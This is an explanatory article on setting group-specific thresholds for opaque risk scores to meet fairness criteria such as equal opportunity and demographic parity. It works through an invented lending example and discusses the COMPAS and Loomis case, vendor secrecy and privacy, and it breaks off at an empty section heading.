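# Fair thresholds for black-box scores: adjusting decisions without access to the model or its inputs

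## Scores, thresholds and three fairness criteria

A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives a person to indicate how likely some later event is, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a student graduating. Institutions turn scores into decisions with a threshold, accepting people who score above it and rejecting the rest. A single threshold can treat groups very differently, either because one group scores lower on average or because the score predicts less well for its members. An institution can correct this without changing the model or its scores by setting a separate threshold for each group, chosen so that the decisions meet some standard of fairness. It can do this without knowing how the model works, as long as it has records of people's scores, their group and what happened to them later.

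Researchers studying school and employment tests worked out the main ideas in the 1970s, as Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018). Hardt, Price and Srebro gave the method its present form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

### A lender with four score bands

An invented example illustrates all the definitions. A lender buys a credit score, R, from an outside firm. The score has four bands, from 1 to 4, and a higher band means that repayment is more likely. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or sex. Here it has two values, Group A and Group B, written as lower-case a and b in the formulas to distinguish the group from the attribute. The lender has records on 1,500 past borrowers.

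| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | All bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
| Group A, defaulted | 250 | 150 | 75 | 25 | 500 |
| Group A, share repaying | 17% | 40% | 67% | 89% | 50% |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Group B, defaulted | 150 | 90 | 45 | 15 | 300 |
| Group B, share repaying | 21% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 40% |

The sixteen counts of people by band, group and outcome give the joint distribution of R, A and Y once each is divided by 1,500. The last column also gives each group's base rate, the share of the group with the good outcome, which is 0.50 in Group A and 0.40 in Group B.

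Suppose the lender uses one cut-off for everybody and wants as few mistakes as possible. A mistake is either a loan to someone who defaults or a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Accepting everyone produces 800 mistakes, and accepting no one produces 700. Accepting bands 2 to 4 produces 490, and accepting only band 4 produces 500. Accepting bands 3 and 4 produces the fewest, 410. In Group A, the lender refuses 150 people who would have repaid and accepts 100 who default. The corresponding numbers in Group B are 100 and 60.

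A general rule explains the result. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give it in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*: to minimize errors, accept a person when the probability of the good outcome is above one half. In both groups more than half of the borrowers in bands 3 and 4 repay, and fewer than half of those in bands 1 and 2. So even a lender free to use a different cut-off for each group could not get below 410. (A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would want a higher bar than one half.)

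### What the criteria require

Write D for the decision, with D = 1 for a loan and D = 0 for a refusal, and read the vertical bar as "given". For any group g:

- the selection rate, P(D = 1 | A = g), is the share of the group that the lender accepts;
- the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = g), is the share of the group's repayers whom the lender accepts;
- the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = g), is the share of the group's defaulters whom the lender accepts.

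The false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, is one minus the true positive rate. Placing the cut-off between bands 2 and 3 gives the following results in the example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 450 / 1,000 = 0.45 | 160 / 500 = 0.32 |
| True positive rate | 350 / 500 = 0.70 | 100 / 200 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 60 / 300 = 0.20 |
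| Share of accepted borrowers who repay | 350 / 450 = 0.78 | 100 / 160 = 0.625 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). The lender fails it, with selection rates of 0.45 and 0.32. Checking it doesn't require knowing who repaid, which is why, according to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could choose its Group A borrowers carefully and its Group B borrowers carelessly and still pass if the selection rates matched. They also object that a lender with perfect foresight would fail where base rates differ, because it would accept exactly the people who will repay, here 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B.

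Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). People who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The criterion doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. The example fails this criterion too, because the lender refuses 50% of Group B's repayers and 30% of Group A's.

Equalized odds is stricter, requiring both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 0 and y = 1. The false positive rates in the example happen to be equal, so the lender violates equalized odds only because its true positive rates differ. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds whatever the base rates, because each group would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate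 of 0. Hardt and colleagues consider this a large part of the two criteria's appeal, since a more accurate predictor makes them easier to meet.

Calibration within groups is a condition on the score and does not depend on a threshold. It requires that, among people in a group who receive the score s, a share s has the good outcome: P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = g) = s. A band number is not a probability, so the lender would first have to assign a probability to each band. A single probability fits both groups in band 2, where 40% of borrowers in each group repay, but not in band 4, where 89% of Group A and 73% of Group B repay. Repayment rates also differ between the groups in bands 1 and 3. The example therefore violates calibration as well as the three criteria for decisions.

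The lender did all this without looking at anyone's group, and it applied the same threshold to everyone. Removing the protected attribute from the model's inputs wouldn't help much either. *Classification* explains that many features, each only slightly related to the attribute, can together predict it quite accurately, so a model without the attribute will use them as a substitute.

### The ROC curve

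Moving the cut-off changes both error rates at once. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows these changes, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and one point for each possible cut-off. With four bands, each group has five points.

| Bands accepted | Group A (false positive rate, true positive rate) | Group B (false positive rate, true positive rate) |
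|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.05, 0.40) | (0.05, 0.20) |
| 3 and 4 | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.50) |
| 2, 3 and 4 | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.80) |
| All | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A lender that accepted applicants at random would accept repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which corresponds to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The further a curve rises above the diagonal, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters. Group B's curve lies below Group A's everywhere between the corners. The area under the curve measures this separation as the probability that a randomly picked repayer outscores a randomly picked defaulter, with ties counting half. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.81 for Group A and 0.70 for Group B, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The score is therefore worse at distinguishing repayers from defaulters in Group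 B, and this is a separate issue from fewer people in Group B repaying.

In this picture equal opportunity means that the two groups sit at the same height, and equalized odds that they sit at the same point. The example's curves share no point except the corners. No pair of ordinary cut-offs can therefore give equalized odds, short of lending to everyone or to no one, and a lender that wants it has to bring in an element of chance. (The false positive rates agree in every row because defaulters spread over the bands in the same proportions in both groups. That is a convenience of the invented numbers, and real scores will seldom oblige.)

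### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that about the same share of defendants rated high-risk reoffended in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that when the groups' base rates of reoffending differ, a rating that meets Northpointe's standard will almost always have unequal error rates.

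Her argument is a piece of arithmetic, and it fits the lending example if one reads "repays" for "reoffends". Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of accepted borrowers who repay. Among the accepted, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV) / PPV. It is also the false positive rate times 1 − p, divided by the true positive rate times p. Setting the two expressions equal gives

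false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate.

For Group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.286 × 0.70, and for Group B it is 0.667 × 0.60 × 0.50; both come to 0.20. If two groups had the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, only the factor p / (1 − p) would differ, so their false positive rates would have to differ too, unless the lender accepted no defaulters or accepted no repayers. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any cut-off that gave a high-risk rating the same PPV for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

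*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores without a threshold. It combines calibration within groups with two balance conditions. The first requires people with the good outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and the second requires the same for people with the bad outcome. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

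In a calibrated score, the scores of a group add up to the number of its members with the good outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. If x is the average score of members with the bad outcome and y is the average score of those with the good outcome, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). This gives x = 1 − y for a group with a base rate of 0.50 and x = ⅔(1 − y) for a group with a base rate of 0.40. Both groups can have the same x and the same y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if a score approximately meets all three conditions, either it must be close to perfect prediction or the base rates must be close to equal. The proof applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

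Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate is p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups share both error rates, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Bargh and colleagues conclude that the two criteria hold together only when base rates are equal or when the classifier accepts good and bad risks at the same rate, as a lottery would. They illustrate this with a bank assessing 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay their mortgages on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. The bank satisfies both criteria if it passes 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. If it instead passes 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, it selects 43% of the experienced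 workers and 34% of the young ones.

So an institution has to choose which fairness criterion to meet, and the theorems don't determine which one it should be. If the lender in the example equalizes its error rates and still accepts some defaulters, accepted applicants in Group A will be more likely to repay than those in Group B. Someone could call that unfair under another definition of fairness.

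### What the adjuster can see

Here, "black box" means that the adjuster, whoever sets the thresholds, sees R, A and Y for a set of past cases but never sees the model or its input features, often because the vendor keeps them secret or privacy rules restrict access. In the example, the adjuster has only the sixteen counts. The adjuster can't tell whether the score depends on income or postcodes, and can't test the model on a made-up applicant.

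Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if one can check it from the joint distribution of score (or decision), group and outcome alone. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration within groups are all oblivious. A derived predictor is a decision rule, possibly randomized, that uses only a person's score and group. The adjuster needs the whole table to design such a rule, but only a new applicant's band and group to apply it.

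Post-processing changes only how the institution uses the model's output, so it works with any trained model. Other approaches change the training data or build the fairness criterion into the training, and they have been studied more. In a 2024 review, Hort and colleagues found 56 publications on post-processing, 123 on changing the data and 212 on changing the training (cited in Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2026).

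### From test scores to risk scores

College admissions offices and employers were in much the same position half a century ago. They had a test score they could not alter and a choice of where to cut it. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether such tests discriminated. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, located the problem in the test: it was biased against a group if predictions from a common formula came out consistently too high or too low for the group's members. This is a relative of calibration. In 1971 R. L. Thorndike argued that fairness lay in the use of a test, and that an institution could reach it with different cut-offs for different groups. He wanted the number accepted to stand in the same proportion to the number who would succeed in every group. (The lender above would fail: the proportion is 450 to 500 in Group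 A and 160 to 200 in Group B.)

Two years later, Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection* proposed the criterion that matters most here, an "equal opportunity model" under which applicants who would succeed if selected have the same probability of selection in every group. Her formula is the one given above for equal opportunity. She assumed that the joint distribution of test score and later performance was normal and known from past experience, and used printed tables to find a cut-off for each group. In one of her cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same line relates test score to predicted performance in both groups, but minority applicants score lower on average. A single cut-off admits 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority. Cut-offs set for equal opportunity admit 16.4% of the minority applicants, and give applicants who would succeed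 a 32% chance of a place in either group.

Cole also saw that the usual rules, which pick the applicants with the best predicted results, lower a group's chances of selection when the score predicts poorly for that group, as it does for the lender's Group B. She thought the institution should bear the consequences of poor prediction, since it had failed to find a better predictor. The loss looked tolerable. Compared with a rule that held everyone to the same minimum probability of success, the expected success rate of those selected fell from 0.88 to 0.81 and from 0.81 to 0.75 in the two of her five cases where the loss was largest.

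In 1976 Petersen and Novick described what is now called equalized odds but rejected it, partly because they mistakenly believed that it required equal base rates, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out. Research on formal definitions of test fairness then nearly stopped. There were too many criteria and no agreed way to choose among them, and Cole herself wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of work had produced no clear procedures for avoiding unfairness.

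Hardt and colleagues arrived at the same criterion in 2016, under the same name and with a similar argument about who should bear the consequences of poor prediction. They dropped the assumption of normal distributions and worked directly from the ROC curves of whatever score an institution has. They also showed how to reach equalized odds by randomizing some decisions.

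## Why the model and its inputs are out of reach

A vendor that sells a risk score chooses the input features, assembles the training data and builds the model, and usually keeps these private. The lender, court or college that buys the score has the scores and eventually the outcomes, but may not know which group each person belongs to. A regulator or outside researcher often has less, sometimes only a table of totals.

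American credit scores are an example. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the credit bureau TransUnion supplied two scores for each person in a large national sample, one of them from its own proprietary model. Staff at the Federal Reserve then joined the credit records to demographic information from the Social Security Administration, which nobody had done before. When Hardt and colleagues tried out their method on these scores, they had only summary figures: the size of each racial group, the distribution of scores within it, and the share of people at each score who did not default. Multiplying the three gives the joint distribution:

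P(R = s, A = g, Y = 1) = P(A = g) × P(R = s | A = g) × P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = g).

In the invented lender's records, two-thirds of the 1,500 borrowers belong to Group A, 22.5% of Group A borrowers are in band 4, and 89% of the Group A borrowers in band 4 repay. Multiplying these gives 200 borrowers, the same count as in the full table.

### Trade secrets

Commercial secrecy is the most familiar reason for a closed model. Hardt and colleagues describe FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, as complicated proprietary classifiers. The scores use features such as the number of bank accounts a person keeps, which could vary with culture and therefore with race. A lender that buys the scores can't check how much this variation affects them.

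COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, is secret in the same way, and in 2016 a court considered whether a judge could use it in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Each runs from one to ten, and higher means riskier, the reverse of the lender's score. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated the scores, so he could not test their accuracy.

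The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had argued that using the scores was like hiding a presentence report from the defendant, which earlier rulings did not allow. The court replied that he and the judge had seen the same report of his scores. He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and he could argue that the scores were wrong. The court accepted that he could not see how Northpointe turned the answers into scores, but it set conditions. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including one that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors.

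The justices learned little about how COMPAS worked. Loomis contended that it counted gender as a risk factor, while the state replied that everyone took the same assessment and that the tool then compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court never settled which account was right, though it held that using gender made the scores more accurate. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers, and the court had turned down a brief that Northpointe offered to file.

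Some checks were possible despite the secrecy. ProPublica's analysis, which the court cited, required only scores, race and records of reoffending. The court also warned that Wisconsin had not yet validated COMPAS on its own population, as New York had. Wisconsin could have done this with past scores and outcomes, without Northpointe's formula.

Loomis's difficulty was common. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), gave the first wide-ranging account of trade-secret claims in criminal cases, where developers of tools for policing, evidence and parole often refuse to explain them to defendants. Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize a trade-secret privilege at all. Defenders of the privilege say that companies would have too little incentive to develop such software without it. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's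 work, Wexler replies that judges can already refuse abusive requests and can issue protective orders, which let the defence examine material without passing it on. But a protective order requires a judge who is willing to impose it. *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018) describes a California case in which the creator of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, refused to show its source code even when the defence lawyer offered to sign a protective order, and the judge did not compel disclosure.

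American law has changed only in places since then. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, to give its code to the defence. Wexler's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a bill in Congress, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, that would have written the proposal into law. Kapczynski (2022) points to largely forgotten Supreme Court cases that rejected trade-secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know. But Chan (2024) found in *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* that developers still routinely invoked trade secrecy over tools that predict reoffending.

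The European Union has gone further in protecting the people being scored. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a case in which a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, business secrecy does not prevent a company from giving the information to an authority or court, which must then weigh both sides' interests. This right belongs to the person scored and doesn't give a phone company or lender that buys scores any means of retraining the model.

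### What the contract leaves

Public bodies often give up access to the model when they buy a system. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this in early warning systems, which colleges use to identify students at risk of not finishing their programmes. Some colleges buy a finished platform, such as EAB Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, and have no part in building the model. Others use a tool such as DataRobot or H2O.ai that automates the choice of algorithm and the preparation of features. The Ontario college in the study used a tool of this second kind. In earlier fieldwork there, the college's data scientists told McConvey and Guha (2024) that they could see little of what the platform did and could not adjust the algorithm it selected. They could improve the model only by adding new features.

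The college had the inputs, which McConvey and colleagues consider typical. Colleges generally keep their student data and receive the scores, but the contract bars them from seeing or changing the model's parameters, architecture or training. The inputs are then of limited use, because nobody can reliably predict how changing them will affect a model they can't inspect. Changing the threshold, however, has a known effect on past cases and directly determines which students an adviser contacts.

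The vendor, in turn, doesn't see the setting in which a college uses its scores. A sensible cut-off depends on how many students the advisers have time for and on whether it is worse to miss a struggling student or to contact one who is doing well. A college is better placed than its vendor to judge both, so there would be reason to let it set the thresholds even if the vendor fully disclosed its model and inputs.

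Many colleges accept these contracts because they lack the staff to build a system or evaluate someone else's, and because public funding covers less of their budgets. In Ontario, the public share of colleges' funding fell from 54% to 32% in a decade. Public bodies also follow purchasing rules written when they mostly bought goods and basic services. Some systems get no review at all because they cost too little to require oversight, or because an agency subscribes to them or accepts them as a donation.

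### Privacy

The features behind a score can reveal much more about a person than the score does. McConvey and colleagues worked with 46 features per student, including citizenship status, first language, part of the postal code and high-school grades. A record that detailed may match only one student, even without a name. The college therefore removed identifying information and scrambled the student numbers before sharing the data. The Federal Reserve likewise received no names or Social Security numbers with its credit records.

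A table of counts exposes far less than individual records. The lender in the example could give an adjuster sixteen counts instead of 1,500 records, with each borrower counted in only one cell. The adjuster would learn that 15 people in Group B defaulted despite being in band 4, but not who they were, what they earned or where they lived.

Tables can still reveal information about individuals when groups are small. If only one member of a group falls in a score band, anyone who knows who that is can see whether the person repaid. Someone can also find a borrower's band, group and outcome by subtracting a table published before the lender added only that borrower from one published after. The Ontario test data included only 42 students of unknown gender. Dividing them among ten score bands and two outcomes would leave about two students per cell on average.

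Hardt and colleagues remark that their adjustment needs only aggregate information, so an institution could carry it out under differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit any single record's effect on the result. They don't develop the idea. Aggregation doesn't protect people from whoever compiles the table, who must first match individual scores with groups and outcomes, as the Federal Reserve's staff did. A lender that sets a threshold for each group must also know every new applicant's group, which the law may not let it record.

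### Cost and portability

An institution that owns its model may still prefer not to change it. Hardt and colleagues chose not to alter training because training pipelines are often already complex, and a fairness requirement would complicate them further.

A new model may need new thresholds, even though the method for setting them stays the same. When a vendor updates its model, the distribution of scores can shift, and thresholds that once equalized the true positive rates may no longer do so. To reset them, the user needs outcomes for people scored by the new model. In credit, these outcomes take time. The Federal Reserve, for example, measured repayment over 18 months. A vendor could avoid much of the delay by running the new model on old cases, if it were willing.

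Commercial language models raise the same problem. A user can turn one into a classifier by describing a person in text and asking for a prediction. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) points out that most ways of making such classifiers fair involve tuning, which is expensive and requires access to the model's weights or internal representations. Users of closed models see only the output and, at best, the probabilities of some of the words the model might have produced. When the paper was written, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely candidates, a limit the paper attributes to the protection of intellectual property. Users can ask the model to treat groups equally, but the results are inconsistent and there is no clear way to improve a request that fails. Xian and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier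 on the probabilities it returns. If the user knows each person's group, this classifier needs only the predicted probability of the outcome from the model, and that probability is an ordinary risk score.

### Does adjustment excuse secrecy?

McConvey and colleagues think adjusting outputs can make a bad arrangement look acceptable. A college can show matching rates on a dashboard while the vendor's features, training data and definition of success stay the same, and students bear the same errors or worse ones. They call this "fairness theatre" and say it happens because the contract leaves the college little else to adjust. They don't suggest that anyone intends to deceive. The adjustment can also add to the secrecy. Two students with identical scores may be treated differently because their groups have different cut-offs, and an adviser who sees only the final list won't know why.

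Their study simulated a college's position using past records. It could show errors moving between groups, but not whether a college that adjusts its outputs then demands less from its vendor. That part of the argument is a prediction, though a believable one. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* notes that secrecy can hide a poor product and leave police and prosecutors relying on advertising. A buyer who can adjust a poor score to meet a fairness criterion has one less reason to check the product itself.

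Hardt and colleagues expect the opposite effect. Under their criteria, the company using a score bears the losses from poor predictions and so has a reason to invest in better ones. This assumes that the company can improve the model. When a lender buys its scores, only the vendor can do that, and the vendor doesn't share the losses unless the lender can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. McConvey and colleagues report that the market for educational technology is concentrated and that a single college has little leverage. Vendors therefore have the least incentive to improve scores for the users who depend on them most. Hardt and colleagues also advise using the adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option, but a buyer of scores lacks those options from the start.

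The best time for a buyer to ask for more is before signing the contract. McConvey and colleagues want contracts to set fairness thresholds, require regular audits and disclosure about the training data and features, and give the buyer a right to have the model retrained. A buyer could also ask the vendor to score some of the buyer's past cases and then compare error rates across groups, which would not require the vendor to reveal trade secrets. But many public bodies lack the expertise to write such requirements or assess a vendor's claims. Audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and vendors limit their cooperation. Building a system in-house requires data scientists, whom these institutions struggle to keep.

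Another option is a model simple enough for anyone to read. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, courts gain little accuracy by using a secret model. Someone would still have to build the simple model, validate it locally and keep it up to date, and a vendor might see little profit in a formula that anyone could copy. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates would also remain, since secrecy doesn't cause it. Seeing the features doesn't settle whether a model is fair, either. Hardt and colleagues argue that going beyond the joint distribution requires subjective judgements about particular features or assumptions about what causes what. Everyone can see that the four-item model uses gender, but they can still disagree about whether it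 should, as the two sides did in Loomis's case.

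## Choosing one threshold for each group

With one cut-off for everyone, the lender in the example makes 410 mistakes and fails both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Separate cut-offs for Group A and Group B can fix either failure, and many pairs work. Refusing everyone satisfies both criteria but results in 700 mistakes. The lender therefore looks for the pair that meets its chosen criterion with the fewest mistakes.

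Write w for a group's share of all applicants, p for its base rate, and TPR(t) and FPR(t) for its true and false positive rates at threshold t. Let C be the cost of a loan to someone who defaults and K the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. The expected cost per applicant is the sum, over the two groups, of

w × [ C × (1 − p) × FPR(t) + K × p × (1 − TPR(t)) ].

With no fairness requirement, the lender does best by accepting anyone whose probability of repaying is above C / (C + K), which is one half when both mistakes cost the same. Equal opportunity requires TPR(t) to be the same in both groups, while demographic parity requires the selection rate to be the same. Under either requirement, choosing one group's threshold determines the other's, so the lender has only one number to choose. Apart from the two costs, every quantity here comes from the joint distribution.

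### Why a threshold is the best rule

A lender could also meet these criteria without a single threshold for each group, for example by accepting bands 2 and 4 and refusing band 3. This is always wasteful if, within each group, a higher band has a higher share of repayers.

Suppose the lender accepts all of Group B's band 2 and none of its band 3. It could turn away two-thirds of band 2, losing 40 repayers and 60 defaulters, and accept two-thirds of band 3, gaining 40 repayers and 30 defaulters. The true positive rate stays the same and the lender makes 30 fewer mistakes. It can keep swapping until everyone it accepts scores at least as high as everyone it refuses. It is then using a threshold, perhaps with a partly accepted band at the cut-off.

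Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, base a proof on this kind of exchange. They consider a court that decides which defendants to detain before trial, based on each defendant's probability of committing a violent crime. One of their criteria, "predictive equality", requires the court to detain the same share of each group's defendants who would commit no violent crime if released. This is equivalent to equal opportunity if release counts as acceptance and committing no violent crime counts as the good outcome.

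Some invented numbers show how the proof works. Suppose the court detains 100 people with a 10% risk while releasing others in the same group with a 40% risk. If it frees the 100, of whom 90 are harmless, it can detain 150 of the riskier defendants, of whom 90 are also harmless, without changing the share of harmless people who are detained. The criterion still holds, but the court now prevents 60 crimes instead of 10. It also detains 50 more people, which is still a net gain because Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that one detention does less harm than one violent crime. Any rule that isn't a threshold allows such a swap. The same result holds for demographic parity, where the court detains the riskiest members of each group. Hardt and colleagues had proposed group-specific thresholds a year earlier but had not proved this result.

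The proof assumes that the court knows each defendant's true probability given all the available features, and that these probabilities spread continuously from 0 to 1. A lender that buys its scores can't assume that. It can still find the best rule among those that use only score and group, as long as it has the score bands in the right order. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, converted the ten COMPAS scores into estimated reoffending rates and warn that these rates need not rise with the score. The lender can check the order in its table of counts and, if necessary, sort the bands by repayment rate before it sets a cut-off.

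### Searching for equal true positive rates

To find the best thresholds for equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues pick a target true positive rate and find the point on each group's ROC curve with that rate. This point determines the group's threshold and false positive rate, and therefore its loss. They add up the groups' losses, repeat this for other targets, and choose the target with the lowest total.

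They don't have to try every target, because the total cost is a convex function of the true positive rate: it falls, reaches a minimum and rises again, with no second dip. The reason is the ranking. To reach more repayers, the lender has to go further down the scores, where each additional repayer comes with more defaulters than the last. Each group's cost therefore curves upwards, and so does the sum. (In the ROC picture, a group's extra cost at a given height is proportional to the horizontal gap between its curve and a straight line touching the curve at the group's cheapest point.)

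Ternary search uses this shape. The lender computes the cost at two targets that divide the range into thirds, then discards the outer third next to the target with the higher cost. In the example, targets of 1/3 and 2/3 give about 523 and 435 mistakes, so the best target can't be below 1/3. The next pair, 0.56 and 0.78, gives about 452 and 457, which rules out anything above 0.78. Twenty rounds narrow the range to a width of about 0.0003. If the score ranks people wrongly somewhere, the cost can have more than one dip, and the search may settle in the wrong one.

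With only four bands, the lender can skip the search. The lender's cost changes linearly between the corners of the two ROC curves, so the minimum must be at a corner.

| Common true positive rate | Mistakes in Group A | Mistakes in Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| 0.20 | 412.5 | 175 | 587.5 |
| 0.40 | 325 | 165 | 490 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 160 | 460 |
| 0.70 | 250 | 180 | 430 |
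| 0.80 | 275 | 190 | 465 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 245 | 545 |
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 800 |

The best common rate is 0.70. In Group A, the lender keeps the same cut-off and accepts bands 3 and 4. In Group B, those two bands contain only 100 of the 200 repayers, and the lender needs to accept 140. It gets the other 40 by accepting each applicant in band 2, which contains 60 repayers, with probability 2/3. This also adds 60 defaulters. The total is 430 mistakes, 20 more than with a single cut-off.

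Only Group B's rule changes, because raising its true positive rate by one percentage point adds one mistake, while lowering Group A's by the same amount would add 2.5. If Group B were more than two and a half times its current size, with the same proportions in each band, the solution with the fewest mistakes would be a common rate of 0.50. The lender would then refuse another 100 repayers in Group A and make no additional loans in Group B. Both solutions satisfy equal opportunity, so an institution that wants to raise the lower rate, not just close the gap, has to add that as a separate condition.

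Suppose the score is continuous and both kinds of mistake count equally, and let r be the probability of repayment at a group's threshold. At the best pair of thresholds under equal opportunity, the average of 1/r over the two groups, weighted by their numbers of repayers, equals 2. Under demographic parity, the average of r, weighted by group size, equals one half. In both cases, if r is above one half for one group, it is below one half for the other.

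### Equal selection rates

The search for demographic parity works the same way, but with a target selection rate. The best common rate in the example is 0.45, and Group A's rule again stays the same. The lender must therefore accept 225 of the 500 applicants in Group B. Bands 3 and 4 supply 160, and the remaining 65 come from the 150 people in band 2, whom the lender accepts with probability 0.43. This gives 423 mistakes.

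| | One cut-off | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan in band 2, Group B | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Selection rate, A and B | 0.45, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.52 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.63 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| Share of accepted who repay, A and B | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.78, 0.56 | 0.78, 0.54 |
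| Mistakes | 410 | 423 | 430 |

Under equal opportunity, the lender accepts a larger share of Group B than of Group A, although fewer people in Group B repay. The score separates repayers from defaulters poorly in Group B, so the lender has to accept many defaulters in order to accept 70% of the repayers. This poor separation also makes equal opportunity the more expensive of the two criteria in this example, though that is not true in general.

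### Why coarse scores need a coin flip

Hardt and colleagues point out that equal opportunity requires no randomization when the ROC curves are continuous. The lender can then adjust each group's cut-off until the true positive rates are equal. With four bands, the only true positive rates both groups can reach without randomization are 0 and 1.

The solution is to randomize in a single band. Benger and Ligett give the general form for a group with finitely many scores. To accept a share m of the group with the highest possible repayment rate, the lender fills its places from the top score down. When it reaches a band that it can't take whole, it accepts each person there with probability

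(m − share of the group in higher bands) / (share of the group in this band).

For Group B under demographic parity, this is (0.45 − 0.32) / 0.30, or 0.43. The coin flip is unnecessary only when m falls exactly between two bands.

Two people in Group B with the same score can therefore get different answers. A lender that dislikes this could accept all of band 2 in Group B, but the true positive rates would still be unequal, at 0.70 and 0.80, and the rule would make 440 mistakes, ten more than the randomized rule. It would be better to ask the vendor for a finer score, if the vendor has one. When a score has hundreds of distinct values, the attainable rates are so closely spaced that a fixed cut-off for each group will nearly always make the two groups' rates close enough to equal.

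### Equal precision

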